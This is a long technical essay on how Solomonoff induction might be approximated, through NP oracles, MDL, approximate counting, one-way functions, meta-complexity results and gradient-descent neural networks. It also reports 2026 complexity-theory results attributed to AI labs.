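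The passage came up in *What would you do with a solution to 3-SAT?*, a discussion on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI. One reply called it a bit poetic, because the smallest circuit for the stock market might not bring much understanding. The circuit would still exploit any regularity in the prices, and one could use that regularity to predict them. If several traders could find such circuits, the old regularities would probably disappear. Another commenter knew that Solomonoff induction is uncomputable and asked how powerful induction could be with only an NP oracle rather than a halting oracle.

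The Shakespeare example can't yet produce a forecast, because a circuit that outputs exactly the existing plays has no next output. To get a forecast, we should look for a small circuit or program that takes the text so far and gives probabilities for the next character. No such program will predict every character with certainty, so we need a score that balances its size against its errors. The standard choice is minimum description length (MDL), which selects the single hypothesis that minimises its own length plus the length of the data when encoded using it. The encoded length of the data equals the hypothesis's total log loss. We can check a candidate's score by running it on the text and adding up the loss, so an NP oracle can find the best candidate here too.

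### Why a short program that fits should predict well

The link between compression and prediction has a precise form, which Anselm Blumer, Andrzej Ehrenfeucht, David Haussler and Manfred Warmuth proved in *Occam's Razor* (1987). The examples come independently from a fixed distribution, and an unknown rule gives each one a yes-or-no label. Suppose that a learner finds a program of at most s bits that labels m examples correctly. In its simplest form, the theorem guarantees that the program errs on at most a fraction ε of new examples, except with probability δ, provided that

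m ≥ (s · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

To prove this, call a program bad if it errs on more than a fraction ε of examples. The chance that a bad program labels all m independent examples correctly is less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most 2^s programs of up to s bits, so the chance that any bad one fits all the examples is below 2^s · e^(−εm). The formula gives the number of examples at which this bound falls to δ.

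For a program of 1,000 bits, an error rate of 1% and a one-in-a-thousand risk of failure, the formula gives (693 + 7)/0.01, or about 70,000 examples. Nearly all of these are needed because of the program's size. Reducing the risk of failure to one in a million would take only about 700 more.

The program must be much shorter than the list of labels. A program that stores all m labels has at least m bits, so no number of examples satisfies the formula for any useful error rate. But the program does not have to be the shortest possible. If the optimiser finds a program of 2,000 bits when 1,000 would have been enough, the learner needs about 139,000 examples instead of 70,000. So a fairly poor optimiser can still satisfy the theorem, as long as the program it finds is short compared with the data.

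### What a single program loses

The theorem covers only independent examples. Solomonoff induction does not assume independence. However, it averages over programs, while a search for the best program returns only one.

Hutter examined this substitution in *Sequence Prediction Based on Monotone Complexity* (2003), replacing M(x) with its largest term, 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the length of the shortest program whose output begins with x. The resulting forecasts converge to the truth on a deterministic computable source, but may not on a noisy one. One reason is that program lengths are whole numbers, so the ratio between the weights of the two possible continuations must be a power of two, such as 1:1, 1:2 or 1:4. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the predictor can never settle on the correct odds of 3:2. The full mixture can, because it adds up the weights of many programs for each continuation.

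MDL avoids this problem by choosing among programs that output probabilities. In *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction* (2004), Jan Poland and Hutter proved that MDL's forecasts converge to the truth if the true source is among the candidates. But their upper bound on MDL's total squared error is proportional to 2^K(μ), while the mixture's bound is proportional to K(μ). If K(μ) is 1,000 bits, the mixture's bound is about 693 and MDL's has more than 300 digits.

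A small example shows that this is not just a weakness of the proof. Suppose there are 1,024 possible sources, numbered from 0 to 1,023. Source i prints i zeros and then ones forever, and each source has a ten-bit program. The true source is number 1,023. A learner that predicts using a single source that fits the data, and breaks ties by taking the lowest number, begins with source 0 and predicts a one. The first symbol is a zero, so it switches to source 1 and again predicts a one. It makes 1,023 mistakes in a row, each with complete confidence. The mixture gives each source equal weight, so it assigns probability 1,023/1,024 to a zero at the first step. Its total log loss over the whole sequence is ten bits.

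A better tie-breaking rule would help here, but the learner still couldn't express uncertainty. In the three-program example, "repeat 01" had 32/33 of the weight after eight bits. A learner that kept only this program would give probability zero to the next bit being a 1, so its loss would be infinite if a 1 came. The mixture would lose about six bits and could keep predicting. Choosing the best program is often good enough when one program has almost all the weight, but the guarantee of a small total error comes from averaging over programs.

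### Forecasting by counting tapes

An NP oracle can also recover the average, because we can write the forecast of the time-bounded universal mixture M_t as a ratio of two counts. Take a tape of t random bits, which is as many as the reference machine can read in t steps, and run it as a program for that long. Let A(x) be the number of tapes, out of all 2^t, on which the output begins with x. A program of ℓ bits is the beginning of 2^(t−ℓ) tapes, so M_t(x) is A(x)/2^t. In the forecast the 2^t cancels:

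probability that the next bit is 1 = A(x1) / (A(x0) + A(x1)).

In the three-program example with 20-bit tapes, 2^15 = 32,768 tapes start with the five-bit program "repeat 01". "Fair coin" prints 01010101 only if the tape starts with its two-bit code followed by those eight bits, which is true of 2^10 = 1,024 tapes. All the tapes in the first group and half of those in the second print 0 next. The predicted probability of 0 is therefore 33,280/33,792, or 0.985, as before.

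Running every tape would take far too long, but we can estimate the counts. Larry Stockmeyer showed how in *The Complexity of Approximate Counting* (1983), and Mark Jerrum, Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani developed the subject in *Random Generation of Combinatorial Structures from a Uniform Distribution* (1986). A simple version of the method removes tapes at random until none is left:

1. Toss a coin for each position on the tape to decide whether to include it, and toss once more to choose "odd" or "even". Keep only the tapes on which the number of 1s in the included positions is odd, or even, as chosen. On average, this removes half of the tapes.
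2. Impose k conditions of this kind, and ask the oracle whether any tape that prints x meets all of them.
3. Repeat with fresh coin tosses, and raise k until the usual answer changes from "yes" to "no".

If 32,768 tapes print x, about 32 of them satisfy ten conditions, so the answer is nearly always "yes". With twenty conditions, the expected number is 1/32, so the answer is nearly always "no". The answer switches from "yes" to "no" at around 15 conditions, which suggests a count of about 2^15. With enough repetitions, the estimate is almost certain to be within a factor of 8 of the true count.

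An error of a factor of 8 is too large for a forecast, but we can reduce it by counting, instead of single tapes, lists of r tapes that all print x. There are A(x)^r such lists, so estimating their number to within a factor of 8 gives A(x) to within a factor of 8^(1/r). With r = 210, the error is about 1%.

An NP oracle can answer all of these questions, because a surviving list of tapes proves a "yes" and is quick to check. If P = NP, an ordinary computer can therefore do the whole calculation in polynomial time. It can also continue a sequence as the mixture would, by sampling the next bit from the estimated probabilities, adding it to the data and repeating.

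The predictor is near-ideal relative to M_t in the strict sense that its total log loss exceeds M_t's by at most a constant. Estimating each count to within a relative error of 1/(3n) adds less than one bit of log loss over a sequence of n symbols. M_t itself loses at most s bits more than a source with an s-bit program that stays within the time limit, so the predictor loses less than s + 1 bits more than that source.

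This answers the LessWrong commenter's question. An NP oracle is enough for near-ideal prediction of every source that runs within the time limit, but it misses slower sources. A halting oracle would cover those too, because it could determine whether M(x) exceeds any given number and so calculate the mixture's forecasts to any accuracy.

Putnam's construction defeats this predictor, as it does M_t, and even with the oracle we must choose a limit in advance. The Speed Prior doesn't require that choice, but Filan and colleagues proved that no polynomial-time method can compute it, even if P = NP.

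### How large a polynomial can be

Polynomial time can still be far too long. Suppose we want to predict a million symbols from sources that take up to n² steps, or 10^12 steps in this case. To keep the extra loss below one bit, the method above needs lists of about six million tapes, each of 10^12 bits. A single question to the oracle would then involve about 6 × 10^18 bits, or nearly 800,000 terabytes. If P = NP and the best algorithm took time proportional to the square of the question's size, a machine performing 10^18 steps a second would need more than a trillion years to answer it.

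Accepting a larger error, an extra loss of a hundredth of a bit per symbol, would reduce the lists to about 600 tapes, and the same machine would then need about 10,000 years per question. Cleverer counting might reduce the time further. Aaronson concedes that a method taking n^10000 steps would be much slower in practice than one taking 1.00000001^n, even though only the first counts as efficient. He defends defining efficiency as polynomial time because polynomial-time methods have usually turned out to be practical. But that experience comes from problems people have solved, and may not apply to a method nobody has found.

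### Optimisers that cannot say no

Gradient descent, the optimiser usually used to train neural networks, adjusts a set of numbers in small steps, each in the direction that improves the score fastest. This requires a smooth function, where a small change to the numbers makes a small change to the score. Programs don't behave like this, since changing one bit may change the entire output.

Turning a search problem into a smooth function doesn't make it easy to solve. In 3-SAT, for example, we look for a setting of on/off switches that satisfies every condition in a list. We can represent each switch by a real number, with 0 for off and 1 for on. For the condition "a is on, or b is off, or c is on", we add the term ((1 − a) · b · (1 − c))², which is 0 if the condition holds and 1 if it fails. We also add a²(1 − a)² for each switch, to penalise values other than 0 and 1. The total can reach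 zero exactly when some setting satisfies every condition, so a method that always found the lowest point of such functions would solve 3-SAT and could serve as an NP oracle. Gradient descent typically stops at a point from which no small step helps, and if the total there is 1, we still don't know whether it could have been 0.

Counting tapes relies on correct "no" answers as much as correct "yes" answers. If an optimiser sometimes overlooks a surviving tape, it will return "no" too early and the estimated count will be too low. If it overlooked the same share of tapes for both possible next bits, the errors would cancel in the ratio. But an optimiser probably finds some kinds of program more easily than others, so its forecasts would lean towards what those programs predict.

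Ruling out a better solution can be much harder than finding a good one. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* gives the example of a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden. Keld Helsgaun found a very short route in March 2003. It took researchers until May 2004, and the equivalent of about 85 years of computing on one machine, to prove that no shorter route exists.

For many purposes, a good solution is enough. In *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow argues that AI and other advances have already brought most of the benefits of P = NP while leaving cryptographic codes unbroken, a situation he calls "Optiland". A learner in Optiland could often find a short program that fits the data. The Occam theorem would then apply to that program, but the learner would have no comparable guarantee for the mixture.

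### Is P equal to NP?

Whether P equals NP was still open in early December 2026, although AI systems had settled several related questions. OpenAI released results on 372 open problems on 6 October, but P ≠ NP was not among them. Aaronson (2026) remarked in *The Mathocalypse* that this was "surely not for lack of trying".

Later that month, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the hardest cases of 3-SAT take time exponential in the number of switches. According to Aaronson, OpenAI's algorithm takes roughly exp(n/√log n) time for n switches. This is a great theoretical advance, but √log n is only about 4.6 even for a billion switches, so the exponent remains enormous. Ryan Williams, a computer scientist who had long doubted the hypothesis, calls the refutation "still a theoretical result" in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*.

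The algorithm also counts satisfying settings exactly, according to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*, and exact counts of tapes would give exact forecasts. But a 3-SAT description of a t-step computation needs at least about t switches. For a source with a 100-bit program that runs for a million steps, trying all 2^100 programs would be far quicker than running the algorithm.

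On 23 November, both companies released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. The proofs show that no general method can compute the permanent of a matrix with only polynomially many additions and multiplications. For a table of 0s and 1s, the permanent counts the ways to choose one 1 from each row without using any column twice. Forecasting needs only approximate counts, so this result is no obstacle to it. Jerrum, Alistair Sinclair and Eric Vigoda showed in 2001 that an ordinary computer with random numbers can estimate the permanent of any matrix without negative entries, to any chosen relative error, in polynomial time.

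VP ≠ VNP does not imply P ≠ NP, but it has changed some expectations. In June, Fortnow predicted that neither people nor machines would settle P versus NP in his lifetime. After the November results, Aaronson felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP might not be far off, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*.

A proof that P = NP would be a much greater surprise, and might not provide a usable optimiser. The cryptographer Nicky Mouha, in Ya Libnan's *AI’s assault on the impossible* (2026), expects that such a proof would make almost all cryptography "theoretically breakable, though not necessarily broken in practice". If P = NP, Levin search already finds solutions in polynomial time whenever they exist, but its constant factor may be astronomically large.

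A proof of P ≠ NP would rule out an optimiser that is fast on every search problem, but fast, near-ideal prediction might still be possible, because the searches needed to predict typical data might not be among the hard ones.

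## How hard is the search problem that prediction poses?

Complexity theorists have shown that a computer can efficiently make near-ideal forecasts of typical data from fast sources if and only if one-way functions do not exist. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert on typical inputs, and most modern cryptography needs one. So a fast predictor that came close to Solomonoff induction on every fast source would break most of the codes in use. Few experts expect such a predictor to exist, but the data people care about may be much easier to predict than the hardest data a fast program can produce.

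### Running a program backwards

Multiplication is a standard candidate for a one-way function. A computer can multiply two 1,000-digit primes almost instantly, but nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product. A large quantum computer could do it, so cryptographers also use other candidates. P ≠ NP would guarantee only that a problem has some hard cases, but cryptography needs a fast way to generate hard cases together with their solutions. Liu and Pass (2020), in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, note that such a method exists exactly when one-way functions exist.

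A short, fast program can generate data that is hard to predict. Suppose it repeatedly picks two random primes, prints their product and then prints the smaller prime. After enough rounds, the universal mixture would give this program nearly all the weight. Once the mixture had the next product, it would predict the digits of the smaller prime with near certainty. An efficient predictor that did the same would be a fast factoring algorithm.

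In the other direction, a method for inverting functions would give us forecasts. A random source is a program that turns a tape of random bits into data. Suppose we have seen 1,000 symbols, and a function maps each tape to the first 1,000 symbols the program prints from it. Inverting this function on our data gives a tape that produces exactly those data, and running the program further on that tape gives a possible continuation. Chakraborty, Hulett and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions*, describe this inversion as a way to "reverse sample" the randomness behind an output.

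To get the probabilities right, we need to choose at random from all the tapes that fit the data, because an inverter that returned some kinds of tape too often would skew the forecasts. Russell Impagliazzo and Michael Luby showed in 1989 that if we can efficiently invert every efficiently computable function, we can also efficiently pick almost uniformly among the inputs that give a particular output.

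Impagliazzo and Levin combined the two directions in 1990. They defined universal extrapolation as sampling continuations in this way for every polynomial-time program, and proved that it is feasible exactly when one-way functions do not exist. The reference machine, run for t steps on a random tape, is such a program, so universal extrapolation includes sampling continuations of a sequence from the time-bounded universal mixture. The tape-counting method used an NP oracle for this, but for typical data an inverter is enough.

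If one-way functions exist, then P ≠ NP, so a proof that they exist would settle P versus NP as well.

### Compression has the same price

Liu and Pass found a similar equivalence for compression. K^t(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps. It is easy to estimate for most strings. Fewer than one 1,000-bit string in a million has a program more than 20 bits shorter than itself, so "about 1,000" is nearly always a good estimate. It is much harder to recognise the rare strings that have short programs, or to compute the exact value.

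Liu and Pass proved that one-way functions exist if and only if K^t is mildly hard on average, meaning that for some polynomial p, every efficient algorithm gives the wrong value for at least a fraction 1/p(n) of n-bit strings. The equivalence holds for every polynomial time limit that is at least slightly greater than the string's length.

The proof of one direction uses a function whose inversion would reveal K^t. The function takes a number ℓ and a program of ℓ bits, and outputs ℓ together with whatever the program prints within t steps. To find K^t(x), we try to invert the function on (1, x), (2, x), (3, x) and so on. The first success gives both K^t(x) and a shortest program. An inverter may fail on some outputs, but it cannot fail on many random strings. Every n-bit string has a program only slightly longer than n bits, so the function outputs each string not much less often than coin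 tosses would.

The proof of the other direction uses a pseudorandom generator, a fast program that expands a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient test can distinguish from coin tosses. Such generators exist if one-way functions do. The generator's output has a short, fast program (the generator's code plus the seed), whereas a random string almost certainly has none. Anyone who could compute K^t for every string could therefore tell the two apart.

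An algorithm that is right about most strings might still be wrong about all the generator's outputs, because these are usually a tiny minority of strings. Liu and Pass solve this with generators that lengthen the seed by only about log n bits and lose very little of its randomness. The generators' outputs are then so common that the algorithm must get some of them right, which is enough to break the generator.

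Together with the 1990 result, this means that typical strings can be efficiently compressed to their shortest fast programs exactly when universal extrapolation is possible.

### A generator with a 256-bit seed

An example shows how far an efficient predictor can fall short of the ideal. Suppose a source draws a random 256-bit seed, feeds it to a secure pseudorandom generator and prints the output, and the generator's code takes 400 bits on the reference machine. The code and seed together make a 656-bit program that prints the data, so the universal mixture loses at most 656 bits in total, however long the output is.

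At first, the mixture does no better than chance, because "fair coin" has a much shorter program than the true one and so starts with far more weight. If "fair coin" takes 2 bits, as in the earlier example, it starts with 2^654 times as much. It loses half its weight with every symbol, so the two weights are equal after 654 symbols. Ten symbols later, the true program has about 1,000 times the weight of "fair coin", and from then on the mixture predicts almost perfectly. The time-bounded mixture does the same, because the generator is fast.

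No efficient predictor can match the mixture on the generator's output. On real coin tosses, every predictor loses at least one bit per symbol on average. If an efficient predictor lost noticeably less on the generator's output, we could tell that output from coin tosses by running the predictor and adding up its loss, so the generator would be insecure. Over the first million symbols, an efficient predictor therefore loses about a million bits, while the mixture loses at most 656.

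This remains true only while the generator is used within its security limits. With enough computation, one could try every seed, but there are about 10^77 of them, and a machine that tried 10^18 a second would need more than 10^51 years.

Encrypted text is a similar case. A good predictor might compress a book of 8 million bits to 2 million. If someone encrypts the book with a secure cipher, an efficient predictor without the key loses almost 8 million bits on the ciphertext. The universal mixture still loses only about 2 million, plus several hundred for the cipher and the key. To come close to Solomonoff induction on this data, a predictor would in effect have to break the cipher.

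### From typical data to every source

An inverter only has to work on typical outputs, so the 1990 result makes no promise about a particular source whose data are unusual for the mixture. Researchers measure one kind of unusualness by computational depth:

depth of x = (the time-bounded mixture's log loss on x) − K(x).

A long run of zeros has little depth, because a short, fast program prints it. A random string also has little depth, because no program can compress it, however long it runs. A deep string has a short program, but every short program that prints it is slow.

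Even a fast source can produce deep data. For example, a 1,000-bit string may have a 100-bit program that is too slow to finish within the time limit, and no other program that can compress it within that limit. The string's depth is then about 900. But a program that stores the string and prints it repeatedly is fast and only slightly longer than 1,000 bits.

The running time of the standard extrapolation method grows exponentially with depth, so it could take around 2^900 steps on this string. To see why, suppose an inverter fails on a fraction 2^(−k) of the mixture's outputs. A slow program could list all the failures, and we could describe any one of them by its place in the list. This saves about k bits, so every failure is at least about k bits deep. To rule out failure on data of depth k, we need an inverter that fails less often than 2^(−k), and that may take about 2^k times as long.

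*Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* explains a way around this problem that Shuichi Hirahara and Mikito Nanashima published in 2026. They assume that an efficient algorithm can estimate time-bounded complexity. For every string x and time limit t, its estimate must lie between K(x) and K^t(x), give or take a term of order log n, where n is the length of x. The algorithm doesn't have to produce a program. They prove that, under this assumption, near-ideal prediction is feasible for every fast source, including those with deep data.

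The data consist of m symbols of n bits each, and the source has an s-bit program that runs within t steps. The predictor samples the next symbol, and its probabilities must be within ε of the true ones at all but a fraction δ of positions. The distance here is the largest difference between the predicted and true probabilities of any event. This is a weaker guarantee than Solomonoff induction offers, because the total error may keep growing with the length of the data.

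### Splitting the past in two

The proof treats old data differently from recent data. We cut the sequence into long blocks. To predict the next symbol, we let every candidate program read all the earlier blocks as if they were in a file, called the advice. A candidate only has to reproduce the symbols seen so far in the current block, called the context.

This helps with the repeated string because, once the string has appeared in full in an earlier block, a very short and fast program can copy it from the file. The current block therefore has almost no depth given the file.

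For other sources, the saving follows from two facts about depth, both of which hold if the assumed estimator exists. First, fast computation creates little depth, so data from a source with an s-bit program almost always have a total depth of at most about s. Second, depth obeys a chain rule, so if we measure the depth of each block given the earlier ones and add the results, the sum exceeds the total depth by at most about log t per block.

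Suppose s is 1,000 and t is 2^40 (about a trillion steps), ignoring the constant factors in the theorem. With 25 blocks, the depths add up to at most 1,000 + 25 × 40 = 2,000, an average of 80 per block. The exponential factor in the running time is then about 2^80, or t², for an average block, whereas it could have been 2^1000 without the split.

The accuracy follows from the dominance argument behind the classical error bound, except that the candidates start afresh in each block, which adds about log t bits of loss per block. In the example, the expected excess log loss is again at most 1,000 + 25 × 40 = 2,000 bits, or 80 per block. If each block has 80,000 symbols, that is 0.001 bits per symbol. At least 90% of the forecasts then have an expected excess of 0.01 bits or less, which puts them within 0.1 of the true probabilities.

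This takes 2 million symbols in all. In general, the method needs on the order of s/(ε²δ) symbols, about as many as the theory without time limits requires. But it is fast only if we accept a fixed proportion of bad forecasts, because some blocks are deeper than average. To cover 90% of the blocks in the example, we might have to allow for a depth of 800 and a factor of 2^800, or t^20.

Hirahara and Nanashima's full proof avoids this, and its running time is also polynomial in 1/δ. But it needs much more data, on the order of n²s/(ε⁶δ⁵) symbols. For one-bit symbols and the numbers above, that is 10^14 symbols instead of about a million. Whether the smaller number is enough was still open when the survey appeared on 14 October 2026.

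### Is prediction as hard as optimisation?

If P = NP, the estimator exists, because one could then compute K^t exactly. The estimator would also exist under a weaker assumption, in the possible world Impagliazzo called Heuristica, where NP problems have hard cases but are easy on typical inputs. Near-ideal prediction would be possible there for every fast source.

Nobody knows whether the reverse holds, that is, whether an efficient estimator would make NP problems easy on typical inputs. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* lists this as a central open question. Nor does anyone know whether an efficient algorithm for computing K^t exactly would imply P = NP. Prediction may therefore be an easier problem than optimisation in general.

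Impagliazzo described another possible world, Pessiland, in which many NP problems are hard on typical inputs but one-way functions do not exist because nobody can generate hard problems together with their solutions. Strong general optimisers would be impossible there, even for typical problems, but universal extrapolation would be feasible for typical data.

### Five learning paradises

A task less demanding than extrapolation might avoid the cryptographic obstacle. The survey compares five tasks that it calls learning paradises, because efficient methods for them would far exceed what researchers can now achieve.

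| Learning paradise | What the learner gets | What it must do |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation | The beginning of a sequence from any fast source | Sample the next block with nearly the right probabilities |
| Distribution learning | Independent samples from any fast source | Write a program that produces similar samples |
| Agnostic learning | Examples with labels that may be noisy | Label new examples almost as well as the best circuit of a given size |
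| PAC learning with queries | Examples labelled by a small circuit, and the labels of any inputs it asks about | Label nearly all new examples correctly |
| Heuristic learning | Examples labelled by a rule that a fast program has picked at random | Do slightly better than guessing, on average |

A method for any of these tasks gives a method for the tasks below it in the table. For example, an extrapolator can learn a distribution if we write independent samples one after another and have it continue the sequence. Each continuation is a new sample from nearly the same distribution.

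If one-way functions exist, as most cryptography assumes, then some functions cannot be learned efficiently, even by heuristics. These include pseudorandom functions, which use a secret key to assign a bit to every input. Without the key, no efficient test can tell these bits from coin tosses. Suppose an efficient learner could study many inputs with their bits and then predict the bit for a new input 51% of the time. On real coin tosses, it would be right only 50% of the time. Counting its successes on new inputs would therefore distinguish the function's bits from coin tosses, so the function would not be pseudorandom.

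All of this is consistent with the success of practical machine learning. The paradises require success on every small circuit or every fast source, and nobody has shown that practical methods achieve this or can break standard cryptography.

### Predicting labels under every fast source

Some prediction remains possible for every fast source, even if cryptography is secure. *Learning with Simulators* (Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that receives a series of items, guesses a yes-or-no label for each one, and finds out the correct label after each guess. The learner doesn't have to predict the items themselves. The items may depend on one another in any way, and the learner knows only that some program generates them within a given polynomial time.

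The rule behind the labels must come from a known class with a small VC dimension. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of items that rules in the class can label in every possible way. For example, suppose each rule labels numbers above some threshold "yes" and numbers below it "no". These rules can give a single number either label, but none can label 3 "yes" and 5 "no", so the class has VC dimension 1.

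Voitovych and colleagues prove that a single algorithm learns any such class under every source that runs within the time limit. The proportion of mistakes goes to zero as the number of rounds grows. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw complete sequences from a time-bounded universal mixture, by running the reference machine on random tapes, and collect items from them.
2. List every way in which rules in the class could label these items. A small VC dimension keeps the list fairly short.
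3. Train a standard learner on each labelling, which gives one candidate rule per labelling.
4. Predict the real labels by choosing among the candidates at random, with weights that fall each time a candidate makes a mistake.

This is possible because the mixture gives the data at least 2^(−s) times the probability that any source with an s-bit program gives them. The sampled items therefore have some chance of resembling the real ones, whatever the source is. The algorithm draws these samples by running random programs, which is easy, and never needs the mixture's probability for a particular sequence, which would be hard to work out.

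The result assumes that the labelling rule belongs to the class and is fixed before the data appear. It also assumes that the algorithm has a subroutine that finds a rule in the class to fit any set of labelled examples. The running time grows as T^d, where T is the number of rounds and d is the VC dimension. The algorithm therefore cannot break a pseudorandom function with a 256-bit key, because the class of all 2^256 such functions may have a VC dimension as high as 256, and the subroutine would have to find the key to fit the examples.

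The error bound is also much weaker than "goes to zero" suggests. If the algorithm draws N sequences, the expected number of mistakes is at most, up to a constant factor,

d log T + dT/N + dD + TD / log(1 + N/T),

where D is the KL divergence from the true source to the mixture, or about s bits. For a source with a 100-bit program, getting the last term down to a tenth of T requires log(1 + N/T) to reach 1,000. That means drawing about 2^1000 sequences per round. If we let N grow only as T², we must wait for about 2^1000 rounds. Voitovych and colleagues liken their method to Levin search, and it has the same exponential cost in the length of the program.

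They also show that this trade-off is close to the best possible in general for a learner that can only draw complete sequences from a simulator of the source. If the true rule may lie outside the class, such a learner can fail on a constant fraction of rounds, even when the class contains only thresholds and the simulator is exact.

Both problems disappear if the learner can use the simulator to continue the actual data. The learner then runs in polynomial time, and the bound falls to about √(dT(1 + D)). This holds even if the true rule lies outside the class, though the bound then counts only mistakes beyond those of the best rule in the class. With thresholds, a 100-bit source and a million rounds, the bound is about 10,000 mistakes, or 1%. But continuing the data as the universal mixture would is universal extrapolation, which is infeasible if one-way functions exist. Voitovych and colleagues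 construct simulators that can efficiently continue the data for simpler families of sources, such as linear physical systems with random noise.

### How hard are natural data?

These hardness results all concern unrestricted sources. They show that some fast sources are too hard for any efficient predictor, but they are little guide to how hard it is to predict text, images or the weather. The importance of the hard sources depends on how often they occur. A generator with a 400-bit code has a share of about 2^(−400) in the universal mixture, so it would add practically nothing to a predictor's average loss on data drawn from that mixture. This still counts as a failure in the theorems, because the data grow without limit while the code stays the same length, which makes 2^400 a constant. Real data contain encrypted files and passwords far more often than a share of 2^(−400) would imply,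 but most people don't want to predict them.

Hirahara and Nanashima also give a test that applies to one source at a time and needs no cryptographic assumption. They cut a message of n symbols into blocks of about log n symbols, find the shortest fast program that outputs each block when given the earlier ones, and add up the programs' lengths. They then compare the total with the source's entropy, which is the average log loss of someone who knows the source. An efficient predictor exists for the source if and only if the total exceeds the entropy by no more than about log n bits per block.

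The 256-bit generator fails this test. Its output has an entropy of only 256 bits, but someone with the earlier blocks and limited time cannot describe the next block in less space than it takes to write it out. A source passes if its regularities are easy to find from its earlier output, as with a repeated picture or a coin of unknown bias.

The test has so far covered only a fixed level of accuracy. To get within ε of the true probabilities, the predictor takes about n^(1/ε) steps, up to a constant in the exponent. For ε = 0.1 and n = one million symbols, that could be 10^60 steps. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* lists finding faster methods for higher accuracy as another open problem. Nobody has proved that natural text or images pass the test, so the best evidence about how hard they are to predict comes from the learners people have built.

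## Does gradient descent on neural networks already approximate it?

Gradient descent on neural networks, like Solomonoff induction, tends to favour simple explanations of the data. Researchers have proved several links between the two, but nobody has shown that a trained network's forecasts stay close to those of the universal mixture, or even the time-bounded mixture M_t. Training also produces a single hypothesis by local search, whereas Solomonoff induction averages over all hypotheses.

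### From programs to networks

A neural network is made of simple connected units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, adds the results and passes the total through a fixed function. Most researchers call these numbers weights, but "parameters" avoids confusion with the weights that a mixture gives to its hypotheses.

An informal argument derives these networks from Solomonoff induction in four steps:

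1. Replace programs with logic circuits. Limiting a circuit's size also limits its running time, so the target becomes something like M_t.
2. Make the circuits continuous, so that a small change to a circuit makes only a small change to its output.
3. Improve the circuit by gradient descent. For a few times the cost of running the circuit once, we can calculate how a small change to each parameter would affect the error, even if there are a million parameters.
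4. Approximate the average over hypotheses, since gradient descent returns only one circuit. One method is dropout, which switches off a random half of the units at each training step. Another is to learn a range of plausible values for each parameter instead of a single value.

The second step works because a unit can imitate a logic gate. Suppose a unit has two inputs, a and b, and outputs s(30 − 20a − 20b), where s(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to between 0 and 1. The output is about 0.00005 if both inputs are 1, and at least 0.9999 if either is 0. The unit therefore acts as a NAND gate, and we can build any logic circuit from NAND gates.

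But making the circuit continuous doesn't make it easy to search. When a unit behaves almost exactly like a gate, its output hardly responds to small changes in its inputs. In the example, when one input is 1 and the other is near 0, moving the second input changes the output by less than a thousandth as much. Through ten such layers, the effect shrinks by a factor of more than 10^30, so the gradient provides almost no guidance. Practical networks avoid this by using units that respond more gradually, but then they no longer behave like the exact circuits in the first step.

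### Fitting the data and finding the best circuit

Gradient descent is not guaranteed to find the best network. With enough noise and enough restarts it would eventually find it, but so would guessing the parameters at random. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1988 that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network of only three units can fit a given set of examples.

Defenders of the argument reply that practical networks are far larger than they need to be, so the optimiser has many ways to fit the same data. In Peleg and Hein's *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024), almost every random starting point led to a network with no errors on its very small training set.

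A network that fits the data may be far from the simplest one that does. In 2022 Hirahara proved that finding the smallest circuit that fits an incomplete table of inputs and outputs is NP-hard. An optimiser that could always do this quickly would make it possible to solve every NP problem efficiently, with the help of random numbers. Gradient descent's success at fitting data is no evidence that it can find the smallest circuit.

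A network with the wrong architecture may predict badly even with the best possible parameters. Suppose a layer detects six small patterns at every position in an image of 28 × 28 pixels. A convolutional layer uses the same detectors at every position, so it needs only 54 parameters if each pattern covers 3 × 3 pixels. A fully connected layer with the same outputs has about 3.7 million, and has to learn to detect the same edge separately at each position. The training data may not determine all of those parameters, however well we optimise them.

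Solomonoff induction doesn't have this problem, because a short program can define a detector once and apply it everywhere in a loop. An optimiser that searched over programs and scored them by length could find the convolutional design. Minimising the training error of a network that someone has already designed is a different problem, and solving it perfectly wouldn't give the same result.

The claim that gradient descent approximates Solomonoff induction has little content without a measure of distance, because most successful predictors can be described as rough versions of the ideal. One suitable measure is Li and Teng's η, the extra log loss compared with the universal mixture. We can estimate η on artificial data from a known source by comparing a network's loss with the source's entropy, but we cannot tell how small it is on natural text, because nobody can compute the mixture's loss.

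### Sharing work between hypotheses

Some defenders argue that the comparison with brute-force induction understates what neural networks can do. A mixture of programs runs each program from scratch, even if millions of them begin with the same calculation. In a deep network, one edge detector can help recognise cats, cars and handwriting. The network can therefore explore many combinations of parts while computing each part only once.

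With this kind of sharing, context tree weighting computes the exact average of more than 10^45 trees from nine small updates. The closest equivalent for neural networks is dropout. A layer of 1,000 units contains 2^1000 smaller networks, one for each choice of which units to keep, and dropout trains them all together. For a network with one hidden layer and a standard output for classification, halving the hidden units' outgoing weights after training gives exactly the normalised geometric mean of all those networks' predictions.

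However, this average gives every smaller network equal weight, whereas a Bayesian mixture would give far more weight to those that had predicted the data well. The smaller networks also share their parameters, so they can't represent 2^1000 independent explanations. Learning a range for each parameter has a similar limitation, since the usual methods cover only networks near a single solution. Sharing computation helps explain why networks are efficient, but it doesn't by itself produce the mixture's forecasts.

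### Simple functions take up more room

A more careful argument is based on how many parameter settings produce each function. When the reference machine runs random bits as a program, simple outputs are more probable because their short programs leave more of the bits free to take any value.

Something similar may happen in neural networks. In many modern ones, a unit outputs zero whenever its total input is negative. If one parameter keeps that total negative for every input, the unit never affects the network's output, and its outgoing parameters can take any value. A function that needs few units leaves more parameters free, so it takes up a larger share of the possible parameter settings.

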